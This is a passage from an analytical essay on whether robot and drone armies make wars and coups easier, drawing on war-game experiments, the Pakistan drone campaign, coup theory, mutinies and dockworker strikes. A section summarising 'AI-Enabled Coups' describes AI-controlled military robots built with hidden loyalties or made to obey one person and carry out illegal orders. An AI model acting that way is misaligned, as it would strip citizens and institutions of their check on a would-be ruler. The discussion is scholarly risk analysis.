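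Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, extend the argument to autonomous weapons. They expect a government with such weapons to face less anger at home over a war of aggression against a much weaker country. They also expect more small clashes between equally matched countries, any of which could grow into a larger war. They assume, generously, that the weapons kill no more civilians than human soldiers would, so their conclusion does not depend on machines making mistakes, and better weapons would make the problem worse.

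They add that fewer deaths in each war would not reduce total deaths if there were many more wars. If robots halved the deaths in an average war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by 50%. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, AI researchers writing to warn their own field, do not measure how many more wars to expect. Most of the experimental evidence on that question comes from Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist and military officer.

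### Officers choosing how to attack

In his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), Lin-Greenberg asked 78 American officers to imagine that a hostile state had begun to develop chemical weapons and to advise whether to launch a mission to destroy the weapons factory. He randomly assigned them to read about a mission using special forces on the ground, a crewed bomber or drones. In every version, the enemy had a 50% chance of attacking the American force, and the mission had a moderate chance of success.

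Two of the 25 officers in the ground-force group (8%) recommended the mission, compared with 8 of 26 in the bomber group (31%) and 17 of 27 in the drone group (63%). The groups were small, so the percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the drone and ground-force groups. A sample of 303 members of the public showed no such difference. Lin-Greenberg suggests that many of them may have lacked the military knowledge to judge how risky each mission was.

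A third of the 27 officers in the drone group cited the low risk to American forces as their reason for saying yes, while most of those in the ground-force group thought the mission too dangerous or too likely to fail. But 10 officers in the drone group said no. Some doubted that drones could destroy the factory, and others feared that a failed strike would provoke the use of chemical weapons. One lieutenant colonel liked drones because commanders could follow up with cruise missiles or crewed aircraft if the drones failed. An officer who thinks this way could treat a drone strike as the first step in a larger attack.

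Others suggested using cruise missiles instead of a bomber. Cruise missiles let leaders strike without risking a pilot before they had armed drones. In 1998, for example, President Clinton fired them at targets in Afghanistan and Sudan after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies. Unlike a cruise missile, a drone can also watch a target for hours before it strikes and return for another attack.

Lin-Greenberg also ran a war game, an exercise in which players work through an invented crisis. The 28 players, all with military experience, played American air force planners in seven teams. In the scenario, the United States had a base in Dakastan, an ally in a border dispute with its neighbour, Katunia. Each team had to photograph a suspected training camp on the Katunian side of the border, using a crewed reconnaissance plane, an unarmed Predator drone with similar cameras, or both.

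Six teams sent only the drone. The seventh also sent the crewed aircraft, because it thought Katunia would be less likely to fire if people were on board. Every team mentioned the danger to a crew, and one player worried about seeing captured Americans paraded on television. However, the teams had to send at least one aircraft, and Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that the game shows which aircraft officers prefer, not whether having drones would lead them to fly missions they would otherwise have refused.

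A case from 2017 comes closer to showing that. Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft but had rarely flown them into Pakistan. After it built up a drone fleet, it sent drones into Pakistani airspace several times in one year, and Pakistan shot one down that June. Lin-Greenberg says drones may have enabled these flights. Iran may also have had new reasons to watch the border, so the timing alone does not prove that drones enabled the flights.

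### After the enemy shoots one down

In another round of the game, Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams lost a drone, and three lost a plane with its crew of four. Lin-Greenberg reports in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that all three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes in response, while none of the teams that lost a drone did.

The teams that lost a drone chose responses such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. Two of the three teams that lost a crew planned to bomb Katunian military targets. The third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

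Seven teams is a small sample. But if the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers about a similar scenario. They favoured a milder response to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

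Real incidents broadly fit this result. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia denied having lost any aircraft. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, and imposed sanctions on Turkey.

Two American cases are less clear. In 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference", and the United States responded with a cyberattack. But the loss of the drone nearly led to air strikes on Iran, which Trump had approved and then called off at the last moment. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 people on board. The United States sent a large force to the area but did not attack.

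Lin-Greenberg considers the objection that leaders save drones for unimportant missions, which would make drone losses look harmless. He replies that China has used drones over disputed seas and the United States has flown them near Russia. He accepts that restraint could wear out if a country kept losing drones, and some teams that lost one threatened to use force the next time. In a separate game, players were more willing to shoot at a drone than at a crewed aircraft, so countries that use drones may also face more shootdowns.

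In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Whether this means more wars depends on the size of both effects. If drones doubled the number of clashes, for example, there would be more wars only if the chance of each clash becoming a war fell by less than half. His experiments do not establish the size of either effect.

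*How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) mentions Russia's frequent drone flights into NATO territory that year as a recent example. About 20 Russian drones entered Poland on one night in September 2025. NATO aircraft shot some of them down, but nobody attacked Russian forces in return. Less than two weeks later, three piloted Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace, which didn't lead to fighting either. Russia evidently didn't need drones to take such risks, though drones let it take them more often.

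In May 2025, India and Pakistan used drones against each other in large numbers for the first time, but the crisis still escalated. The fighting had begun with Indian strikes on Pakistan. After two days of drone attacks, the two countries hit each other's air bases with missiles, and then agreed to a ceasefire.

Lin-Greenberg's theory explains restraint by the side that loses a drone. The side attacked by a drone may have lost people and has no similar reason to hold back. In a war of conquest, a country that lost a province to ground robots would have good reason to fight even if no foreign soldier crossed the border. The players in his games were also trying to avoid a war, as most American planners would in such a crisis. A leader who wants a war might respond to the loss of a drone with more than a diplomatic protest.

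### Cheap force and believable threats

A leader can also use robots to make threats. One theory, which Fearon helped to develop, holds that a threat is believable when making it requires a sacrifice that a bluffer would not accept. Sending 10,000 soldiers to a border is expensive and puts them in danger, so it suggests the government is serious. Sending drones requires a much smaller sacrifice, so under this theory it should convince nobody.

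The political scientist Amy Zegart argues that drones may make an opponent give in sooner, because the opponent also considers how long the other side could go on fighting, and drone attacks cost so little that a country can keep them up for years. Her survey of 259 foreign military officers found that costly gestures were less convincing than scholars had assumed, and that drones could show determination in other ways.

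If Zegart is right, robots could help an aggressor win concessions without fighting, and this effect would not show up in a count of wars. However, her argument is about future drones that can survive modern air defences and opponents that have no armed drones. The officers surveyed also did not have to decide whether to give up territory.

### Libya and the War Powers Resolution

In 2011 the American government used the safety of its soldiers as a legal argument for continuing a military campaign. Under the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, the president must withdraw American forces from "hostilities" within 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress approves. That March, the United States joined an international bombing campaign against Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, and President Obama continued past the deadline without Congress's approval. According to Sauer and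 Schörnig, White House lawyers argued that he did not need it. They said the campaign did not amount to hostilities because it was limited and involved no American ground troops, and so carried no risk of American deaths.

Congress did not force President Obama to stop the 2011 bombing campaign in Libya. In June the House of Representatives voted against authorising the campaign, but it also rejected a bill to restrict the money for it. The bombing went on until after Gaddafi's death in October.

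This argument can also be made about wars fought mainly with crewed aircraft. The United States used armed drones in Libya, but it and its allies relied mostly on crewed aircraft, which Libya's weak air defences could hardly threaten. In 1999 President Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. Congress voted money for that war but never authorised it, and no American died in combat. A robot army would extend the argument to ground fighting. If the absence of American casualties means there are no hostilities, a president could in principle send thousands of ground robots into another country without asking Congress, unless Congress first changed the law or the courts rejected this reading.

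### The covert drone campaigns

The CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan is stronger evidence that leaders use force more often when it is safe for their own side. The agency carried out more than 400 strikes there between 2004 and 2018, more than 100 of them in 2010, although the United States was not at war with Pakistan. Presidents of both parties relied on a law that Congress passed days after the attacks of September 2001, so they did not need a new vote.

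American troops raided a Pakistani village near the Afghan border in September 2008. Pakistan protested angrily, and the United States did not make such raids a regular practice, but its drone strikes multiplied. Probably no president would have sent pilots or soldiers into Pakistan 400 times. The drone strikes multiplied partly because they kept Americans safe, but also because drones could follow a suspect for hours and Pakistani officials privately accepted many of the strikes while condemning them in public.

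The strikes also killed civilians. In 2016 the American government said that 473 strikes outside its main war zones between 2009 and 2015 had killed between 64 and 116 civilians. Independent counts were much higher. Critics cited by Sauer and Schörnig feared that public anger over the strikes would strengthen the militants and prolong the conflict. Almost no Americans died in the campaign, so the deaths it caused put little pressure on the presidents who ordered it.

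As Lin-Greenberg's theory would predict, the campaign never grew into a war between the United States and Pakistan. It was a long series of attacks on individuals and small groups, with no attempt to take or hold territory. It is good evidence that drones lead to more raids, but much weaker evidence that robots would lead to more invasions.

### Countries that buy armed drones

Lin-Greenberg thinks that comparing how much countries fight before and after they acquire armed drones is a poor way to answer this question, because governments publish little about how they use drones. Such comparisons are also hard to interpret because countries that expect to fight have more reason to buy drones.

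Comparing conflict rates between countries with and without drones can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries expect a conflict and each has a 50% chance of one, while the other 80 each have a 5% chance. Drones change neither figure. If 12 of the 20 and 8 of the 80 buy drones, about 32% of drone owners will have a conflict, compared with fewer than 10% of the rest. Drone owners would fight more than three times as often even though drones had no effect.

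Azerbaijan bought armed drones from Turkey shortly before it attacked Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh in September 2020. But it had wanted the territory back since losing control of it in the early 1990s, and it had been arming for years. The drones destroyed many Armenian tanks and guns and helped Azerbaijan win in 44 days. Nearly 3,000 Azerbaijani soldiers still died. If drones influenced the decision to attack, they probably did so by making victory more likely rather than by making the war safe for Azerbaijan's troops.

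A fairer comparison would use countries that gained access to drones for reasons unrelated to their own plans, such as China's entry into the export market. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because many buyers are already at war. Ethiopia, for example, obtained armed drones from abroad in 2021, after months of fighting in its Tigray region.

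## Soldiers who can refuse to obey

Soldiers who refuse an order can stop an operation the same day, while voters and families may take months or years to make a war unpopular. Soldiers' ability to refuse matters most when a leader wants to use the army at home.

### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler from enemies is also strong enough to remove the ruler. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites figures showing that coups accounted for more than two-thirds of unconstitutional leadership changes in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

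Rulers have protected themselves from coups by keeping the army weak, paying its officers well, or choosing officers from a group that benefits from the regime. Saddam Hussein, for example, filled Iraq's security forces with members of his own Sunni Arab minority. A weak army is less useful for attacking a neighbour, so the fear of a coup can limit what a ruler does abroad.

McMahon and Slantchev built a model of the dilemma. A ruler gives a general military resources m. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup against the ruler's own guards, whose strength is 1. Whoever is in charge afterwards must face an outside threat of strength T. If the general is as competent as the ruler, then:

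- chance that a coup succeeds = m ÷ (m + 1)
- chance that the general beats the outside threat = m ÷ (m + T)

Ruling is worth 1 to the general, serving a ruler who survives is worth b, and attempting a coup costs him c. He gets nothing if the coup fails or the outside enemy wins. He therefore attempts a coup only if:

- chance of beating the threat × (chance that the coup succeeds − b) > c

Suppose m is 3, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, so a coup would succeed 75% of the time. If the outside threat is as strong as the army, the general has a 50% chance of beating it. The left side is then 0.225, and he attempts the coup. If the threat is four times as strong as the army, his chance falls to 20% and the left side to 0.09. He then stays loyal, because he has little to gain from seizing a state that an enemy will probably destroy.

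McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a serious threat does not by itself make a coup more likely. A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always keep the general loyal, though sometimes only by weakening the army. Problems arise when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the enemy may give the general enough resources to tempt him into a coup, and one who underestimates it leaves the army too weak to win.

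A ruler who commanded machines directly would have no general to fear, and so could build as strong a force as the state could afford. Robots might therefore make a ruler more dangerous to other countries even if the public did not care about casualties. But the ruler's orders would have to reach the machines without passing through anyone else. Otherwise the ruler would have to fear the officer in charge of the robots, who would command a force that obeyed him even in a coup.

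Armies can also fail a ruler without attempting a coup. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* points out that they can decline to defend the ruler against an uprising. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers have less reason to fight for the old one.

### How officers choose sides in a coup

About half of all coups fail. Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants to find out why. According to a review in War on the Rocks, he describes coups as coordination games, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the others do, and rejects the idea that they work like battles or violent elections. An officer who likes the government may still join a coup if he expects everyone else to join, because he does not want to be on the losing side.

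The plotters therefore need to convince other officers that the coup has already succeeded. Singh calls this "making a fact". Australian Outlook's review of the book describes how plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has joined them. It also reports that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, perhaps because they can use the normal chain of command to create that impression.

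A soldier who refuses an order alone can expect a court martial, but will probably escape punishment if thousands of others refuse too. Refusals therefore tend to stay isolated or to spread very quickly.

Robots would not choose sides by guessing who was winning. Plotters who controlled a robot unit would start with a force that could not hesitate or switch sides, and human officers who saw it might decide that resistance was hopeless. But if the government controlled the robots, plotters could not bluff them into joining the coup. Robots would strengthen whichever side controlled them at the start, whether that was an elected government or the plotters.

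### Uprisings and coups that soldiers decided

In March 1917, by the modern calendar, strikes and bread protests filled Petrograd, then the Russian capital. Tsar Nicholas II ordered the garrison to restore order, and on 11 March soldiers shot dozens of demonstrators. Men of the Volynsky regiment who had taken part decided overnight not to do so again. The next morning they killed their captain and went to nearby barracks to bring out other regiments. Tens of thousands of soldiers had joined them by evening. The tsar sent troops from the front, but they turned back without attacking the city. His senior generals then advised him to abdicate, and he did on 15 March.

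The mutiny removed the ruler but did not end the war. The new government launched an offensive that summer, which collapsed partly because many units refused to attack. Russia left the war only in March 1918, after the Bolsheviks had taken power.

In August 1991, commanders in Moscow defeated a coup by refusing to attack. Senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the city. Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building, surrounded by large crowds and a few tank crews who had changed sides. The plotters prepared an assault, but commanders of the units chosen for it, including the KGB's Alpha group, were unwilling to carry it out. On the third day the defence minister ordered the troops to leave. Some commanders described their refusal only after the coup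 had failed, when they had reason to exaggerate it. The case fits Singh's theory well, because Yeltsin's public defiance showed officers that the plotters had not yet won.

President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia kept his army small and relied mainly on the police. The police killed many protesters in December 2010 and January 2011, but the protests spread. The army went into the streets and largely held its fire, and Ben Ali fled on 14 January. Early reports credited the army's chief of staff, Rachid Ammar, with refusing an order to shoot, but it is doubtful that he received one. The army contributed mainly by leaving the president undefended, as in Paine's account.

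### Cases in which enough troops obeyed

In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused a direct order to enforce martial law against a student-led protest movement. On 18 May he had left hospital, where he was recovering from a kidney stone, to receive the order, which was to bring 15,000 armed soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles to the city within two days. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) is a condensed English transcript of his court martial in 1990.

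Xu objected that the protests were a political matter, that the police should be enough if the government needed force, and that soldiers could not tell good people from bad in a crowd. He said his superiors had appointed him and could also dismiss him. But he agreed to pass the order on by telephone to the 38th's political commissar. He told the court he had thought the unit should carry out the order and only he would stay out of it. His lawyer called this "passive non-execution" and contrasted it with obstructing the troops or inciting a rebellion.

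Xu was on trial and had reason to play down his resistance, and he disputed some of the statements that witnesses attributed to him. But his refusal clearly did not stop the operation, and he went to prison for five years. Foreign reporters heard about the refusal, and he was called a hero in leaflets in Tiananmen Square, but other commanders obeyed. According to his own notes, the whole deployment was 50,000 troops, so his army was less than a third of it, and that army marched without him. On the night of 3 June, soldiers, including men of the 38th, shot their way into the city and killed hundreds of civilians, possibly thousands.

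In Syria, far more soldiers refused. President Bashar al-Assad's army in 2011 consisted largely of conscripts, most of them Sunni Muslims like the majority of the protesters. Assad and a large share of his officers were Alawites, a minority of roughly one in ten Syrians. Tens of thousands of soldiers deserted over the next few years, and some of them formed rebel units. Assad kept many units he distrusted away from the protests and relied on a smaller number he trusted, such as the Fourth Division, which his brother Maher led.

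The desertions helped turn the uprising into a civil war but did not bring Assad down. They left him short of reliable soldiers, and he came to depend on Lebanon's Hezbollah, on militias backed by Iran and, from 2015, on Russian aircraft. In December 2024, when these allies could no longer help him much, his soldiers abandoned their positions ahead of a rebel advance and he fled the country within two weeks.

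These cases suggest that rulers who cannot trust their soldiers would gain most from robots. Nicholas II and Assad had large but unreliable armies, and even a few thousand reliable machines might have helped them greatly. China's leaders would have gained little in 1989 because they had enough obedient soldiers.

### Refusing to attack

Soldiers have also limited what their commanders could do in wars between states. In the spring of 1917, after a disastrous offensive, men in about half of the French army's divisions refused to return to the attack, although most were willing to keep holding the trenches. The new commander, Philippe Pétain, had some mutineers shot, improved leave and food, and put off large offensives.

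This is unusually direct evidence for the assumption that soldiers are more willing to defend than to attack. A robot would attack as readily as it would defend. But the French soldiers were trying to recover their own country's territory, so they objected to hopeless attacks rather than to conquest. Many armies of conquest, including Germany's in 1941, obeyed without large mutinies.

### Measured effects of defection

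Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence. It counted defections only when the security forces' obedience broke down on a large scale, which excluded ordinary desertions. It found that defections more than quadrupled the chances of success among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown.

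Their method compares successes with failures, so the figure of about 4.4 multiplies the odds of success rather than the probability. If campaigns without defections succeed once for every four failures, their probability of success is 20%, leaving partial successes aside. Multiplying those odds by 4.4 raises the probability to about 52%, which is still a large effect.

Nepstad (2012) reports a much larger number from the same research, that nonviolent movements are 46 times more likely to succeed when security forces defect. This number cannot be a ratio of probabilities. Stephan and Chenoweth found that 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded and that defections occurred in about 52% of those successes, so about a quarter of all nonviolent campaigns succeeded without defections. A probability 46 times as high as that would exceed 100%. If the number is a ratio of odds, defections would raise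 a 25% chance of success to about 94%. Nepstad also reports that defections had no measurable effect on the outcome of armed struggles.

Defection is often unnecessary. Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns managed without it, as did many of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. A robot army would not have protected those governments unless their leaders were willing to use it.

It is also hard to tell how much defection causes success. Soldiers often change sides because they expect the ruler to fall, as Singh's theory predicts. Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections right up to the end of each campaign, so some may have resulted from its approaching victory. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein 2026) re-examined Chenoweth and Stephan's later book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, and found that some results were misreported and others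 changed with small, reasonable adjustments to the statistics. The paper mainly disputes the claim that nonviolent campaigns work better than violent ones, but the estimates for defection come from the same kind of comparison between countries, so their exact size is unreliable.

### Why conscript armies encourage protest

Potential protesters have to guess whether soldiers will shoot. Cebul and Grewal (2022) argue in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* that conscription is one of the clearest signs that soldiers will not. They quote a Tunisian activist, Yassine Ayari, who said in 2011 that his country's soldiers were ordinary citizens from working-class districts who served for a year and were not trained in repression.

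Cebul and Grewal tested this with an online survey during Algeria's mass protests of 2019. They reminded some respondents that the Algerian army consists largely of conscripts. These respondents expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. They thought officers might want to defend the regime but conscripts would resist orders to shoot.

Cebul and Grewal compared countries from 1945 to 2013 and found that conscription roughly doubled the likelihood that a nonviolent campaign would begin in a given year. If that likelihood rose from 2% to 4% a year, for example, the chance of at least one campaign in twenty years would rise from 33% to 56%. They accounted for factors that affect both recruitment and protest, but countries with conscription may still differ from others in ways they could not measure. Syria had a conscript army, and a massacre still took place there.

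If Cebul and Grewal are right, the possibility that soldiers might refuse orders restrains a ruler before anyone gives one, because it encourages people to protest. A ruler who replaced conscripts with robots might face fewer protests even without using force. A professional army already has some of this effect, so countries that have ended the draft have lost part of the check.

### Roff on automated repression

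Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, applied this problem to dictatorships in a 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She starts from a theory that leaders survive by rewarding their winning coalition, the supporters they need to stay in power. A dictator who terrorises the population has to keep the people who carry out the terror satisfied, and people are "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle". Autonomous weapons linked to systems that track people's faces, movements and online activity could do the same job without pay, status or favours.

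Roff argues that the winning coalition would then shrink, and that the dictator could frighten its remaining members into support instead of rewarding them. She expects dictators to want such weapons mainly for use at home. She thinks those who could not build them would buy them, on the black market if necessary.

In a hypothetical army, 10,000 officers each need $20,000 a year in favours to stay loyal, which costs the ruler $200 million a year. If 500 technicians replace them and each demands five times as much, the ruler pays $50 million a year.

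Roff considers the objection that any government needs institutions, which consist of people who want something in return. She agrees, but argues that history is a poor guide because every past system of oppression needed human enforcers. She also accepts that people might eventually rise up against automated terror, and thinks the outcome would depend on the ruler's technology and access to money from natural resources or foreign aid. Her post does not test this reasoning, and autonomous weapons that could pick dissidents out of a city and control its population did not exist when she wrote it.

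### An army loyal to one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends the argument to democracies. It argues that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines that obeyed one person replaced the soldiers, that person could stage a coup without persuading anybody.

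Davidson and colleagues' argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers completely. They say these abilities are far beyond those of early 2025 systems, but that many researchers and industry leaders consider them plausible within five or ten years. Ukraine's ground robots cannot clear a trench or a building as infantry can, so they are still a long way from replacing soldiers completely.

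They also assume that armies would use such machines widely and build them to obey the wrong person. They give several reasons this might happen. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can demand that the machines follow his orders. Designers may find it hard to specify what a machine should do when authorities disagree about the law. And a country that fears losing a war may skip the safeguards. In one of their scenarios, designers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority, and the robots then carry out some illegal orders.

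Forethought also warns that someone could hack military robots, build a hidden loyalty into them, or secretly manufacture a private robot army.

A leader would need to fully automate only a few battalions to stage a coup, because that many have been enough in past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. In Ghana in 1966, for example, several hundred soldiers began the coup that removed President Kwame Nkrumah while he was abroad. A battalion usually has between 500 and 1,000 soldiers, so if three battalions' worth of machines were enough, an army of 100,000 could still be about 98% human when the danger of a coup began.

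Past coup plotters with a few battalions succeeded because the rest of the army stood aside. In a country whose officers expect one another to defend the constitution, a president who sent 2,000 robots against the legislature might face tens of thousands of hostile soldiers. The robots would have to defeat them or convince them that resistance was useless. The risk of a successful coup grows as machines replace more soldiers, because fewer people could intervene.

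Davidson and colleagues add that a ruler who needed human allies to seize power could replace them with machines afterwards. A fully loyal robot army might spare the ruler the guardianship dilemma that new rulers still face after a conventional coup.

### How many people have to agree

A simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that an order succeeds only if everyone involved complies, and that each person refuses with probability 0.1, regardless of what the others do. Then:

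- chance that everyone complies = 0.9 ^ number of people

A ruler who needs twenty people to comply succeeds about 12% of the time. Cutting the number to three raises this to about 73%, six times as high.

However, rulers rarely need everyone to obey, and refusals spread. The next table includes both effects. In its second row, people decide one after another, and once someone has refused, each later person refuses with probability 0.5.

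| Whether refusals spread | Twenty people, all needed | Twenty people, any fifteen enough | Three people, all needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do not spread | 12% | 99% | 73% |
| They spread after the first | 12% | 37% | 73% |

A ruler who can manage without five of the twenty nearly always succeeds if refusals stay isolated, but fails most of the time if they spread. China's leaders were in roughly the first position when they went ahead without General Xu, while Nicholas II failed because refusals spread. A ruler who depends on three irreplaceable people does worse than one whose large army has only isolated refusals, but much better than one whose army is close to mutiny.

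People may also react alike because they share the same information or beliefs. In the extreme case, they all refuse the same one order in ten and obey the other nine. Reducing the number of people from twenty to three then leaves the ruler's chance of success at 90%. Robots would therefore help a ruler most when the army is divided and a few early refusals could lead the rest to refuse.

The 10% chance of refusal would not stay fixed either, because a ruler who needs only three people can choose them more carefully than one who needs twenty. If careful selection lowers each person's chance of refusing to 2%, all three comply about 94% of the time.

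### Whether operators and technicians could refuse instead

The most obvious objection is that the people who run the robots would have a veto, and there are still many of them. A technician can also do more damage than an infantryman, because one faulty software update could ground a whole fleet.

But the people who operate robots would be easier to control than an army. An anonymous commenter on Roff's Duck of Minerva post pointed out that operators of riot-control robots could be fewer than riot police and would leave digital records of what they did. They could also work unarmed in a few buildings, guarded by a few armed loyalists. The records matter because refusal often begins as half-hearted obedience. A soldier can aim over the heads of a crowd without anyone noticing, but operators' video and control logs would show who fired and who hesitated.

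Operators would also be far from the crowd. In Petrograd and Moscow, protesters talked to soldiers face to face and persuaded some to change sides. An operator in a distant building might see the protest only on a screen, and the people around him would be colleagues and supervisors. The reader on Duck of Minerva added that because nobody has to protect a robot's life, robots could use less lethal force than frightened police officers and so create fewer martyrs. This would spare lives but also make protests easier to suppress.

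A ruler could further weaken the operators' ability to refuse orders by selecting them for loyalty. Assad's Alawite minority could not fill a whole army of more than 200,000, so he had to conscript Sunnis he did not trust. A minority of about two million people could easily supply 5,000 operators and mechanics, so a ruler with robots might be able to staff the whole force with loyalists, as Assad could do with only a few divisions.

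### Rival forces and machines that refuse

Many states have several armed services that could resist one another. Erica De Bruin found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside the army's command, as Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état* reports. If each service kept its own robots under separate control, an officer who took over one fleet would still face the other fleets.

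Dividing the military into separate forces protects a ruler from the army, but it may not protect citizens from the ruler. A president who commands every force can order them all to act together, and a presidential guard is meant to be loyal to the president. Separate forces restrain a president only if some of them answer to someone else, such as a state governor or a legislature, or have human officers who would refuse an illegal order.

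Designers could also build machines that refuse unlawful orders. Such machines would not fear a court martial or need to see others refuse first. But machines with the same software would all respond to an order in the same way. With the right rules, the whole force would refuse an order to attack the legislature. The whole force would also obey a leader who found a legal argument that the software accepted, whereas in a human army at least some officers might see through it.

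Davidson and colleagues want machines to refuse illegal orders, but they doubt that armies will readily trust software to overrule a commander who insists that an order is lawful. The protection would also end once the leader could change the software, so it would depend on whoever controls the updates.

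## Workers, taxpayers and suppliers behind the front

An army of robots that obeyed every order would still need people to build the robots, move them to the front and pay for them. If these people refuse, the effect is usually slower than when soldiers refuse, because a strike in a munitions factory takes effect only as stockpiles run down.

### Strikes against a war

On 28 January 1918 several hundred thousand workers in Berlin, many of them from munitions factories, went on strike. The strike spread to other German cities, and perhaps a million people took part. They demanded peace without annexations, more food and equal voting rights in Prussia. The army put large factories under military control, courts martial tried strike leaders, and the authorities sent thousands of strikers to the front. Most strikers were back at work within about a week. In March Germany forced Russia to give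 up Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic lands, and then began a huge offensive in the west.

Conscription helped the government break this strike, because the authorities could revoke munitions workers' exemption from the army. A ruler who relied on robots and had no draft could not threaten strikers this way.

British workers had more success in 1920. In May, London dockers refused to load munitions onto the Jolly George, a ship bound for Poland, which was at war with Soviet Russia and had just captured Kyiv. The ship sailed without the munitions. By August the Red Army was approaching Warsaw, and the British government threatened to intervene. The Labour Party and the unions set up a Council of Action and threatened a general strike. Britain stayed out of the war, and the unions claimed the credit. But the prime minister, David Lloyd George, had little wish to fight, the public was tired of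 war, and a Polish victory outside Warsaw soon ended the emergency. The strike threat probably strengthened a decision he was already inclined to make, whereas the German strikers had faced generals who were staking everything on victory.

Other refusals had no visible effect on policy at the time. In December 1938 dockers on the American west coast refused to load 8,500 tons of scrap iron for Japan, which was using such metal for munitions in its war against China. *ILWU solidarity with global dockworkers’ action against war and genocide in Palestine* (2026), an article in the socialist newspaper Workers World, treats the action as vindicated by later events. Congress did not give President Roosevelt the power to restrict these exports until July 1940, when Japan's expansion had given him strategic reasons to use it.

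In 1974 workers at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to overhaul engines from the fighter jets of Chile's military government. The engines stayed in the yard for four years, but the government lasted until 1990. Armed robots also need repairs that few people can do, so a similar refusal could keep some of them out of use. The refusal would be less effective if a new machine cost less than the repair.

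### Dockers and arms cargo today

*Instruments of Death* (2026) reports that dockers at Gioia Tauro in southern Italy helped to delay 17 containers bound for Israel after a tip-off from pro-Palestinian campaigners. Its publisher, Progressive International, is a campaign group that supports them. Domenico Macrì, a union leader who had worked at the port for about 20 years, lost his job there in 2023. He calls the dismissal political and is challenging it in court.

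Dockers can stop one shipment more easily than they can stop a trade. No Harbour for Genocide, a group of unions and campaigners, said in Common Dreams' *With 'Largest Coordinated Port Action Ever,' Dockworkers in 22 Countries Strike* that "a cargo refused in one port sails on to the next." Dockers therefore tried to act in many ports at once on 30 October 2026. MarineLink's *Dockworkers Strike Against Arms Shipments at More Than 100 Ports Globally* (2026) reported the day before that more than 25 unions in 113 ports supported the strike. Organisers predicted that it could disrupt over 40% of Mediterranean cargo, while a spokesman for the port of Genoa expected little effect. Dockers did walk out, according to The Chief's *Dockworkers worldwide strike against arms shipments* (2026), but the organisers' figures were forecasts and don't show how much the strike stopped. The strike also lasted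 only a day in most places, so ships could wait for it to end.

*Dockworkers Strike on October 30 Against Arms Shipments to Israel* (hrnews1, 2026) adds that arms can travel by other routes and by air. Drone parts would be especially hard to stop, because a crate of small motors or batteries weighs little and looks like civilian cargo, so dockers might not know to refuse it.

### Mitchell's argument about coal

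In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell offers an explanation for why some workers have far more power than others. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries depended on coal, which travelled from a limited number of mines along a few railways and through a few docks. Managers could hardly watch the miners underground. If miners, railwaymen and dockers stopped work together, they could cut off a country's energy within weeks. Mitchell argues that this position in the supply chain, more than any special solidarity, helped them win voting rights and welfare programmes.

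Oil weakened the coal workers' position. Producing it takes fewer workers, who work above ground under supervision, and pipelines carry much of it. A tanker can also change course if a port is on strike. Mitchell thinks that American and European governments encouraged the change to oil after 1945 partly to weaken the coal unions.

But coal workers did not always win. In 1925 the British government avoided a coal strike by paying the industry a nine-month subsidy, and used the time to build up stocks. The unions called a general strike in May 1926 but gave up after nine days. Oil workers have sometimes been powerful too, and their strikes in Iran in 1978 helped bring down the shah. Workers can take advantage of their position in the supply chain only if they are organised and the government has not prepared for a strike.

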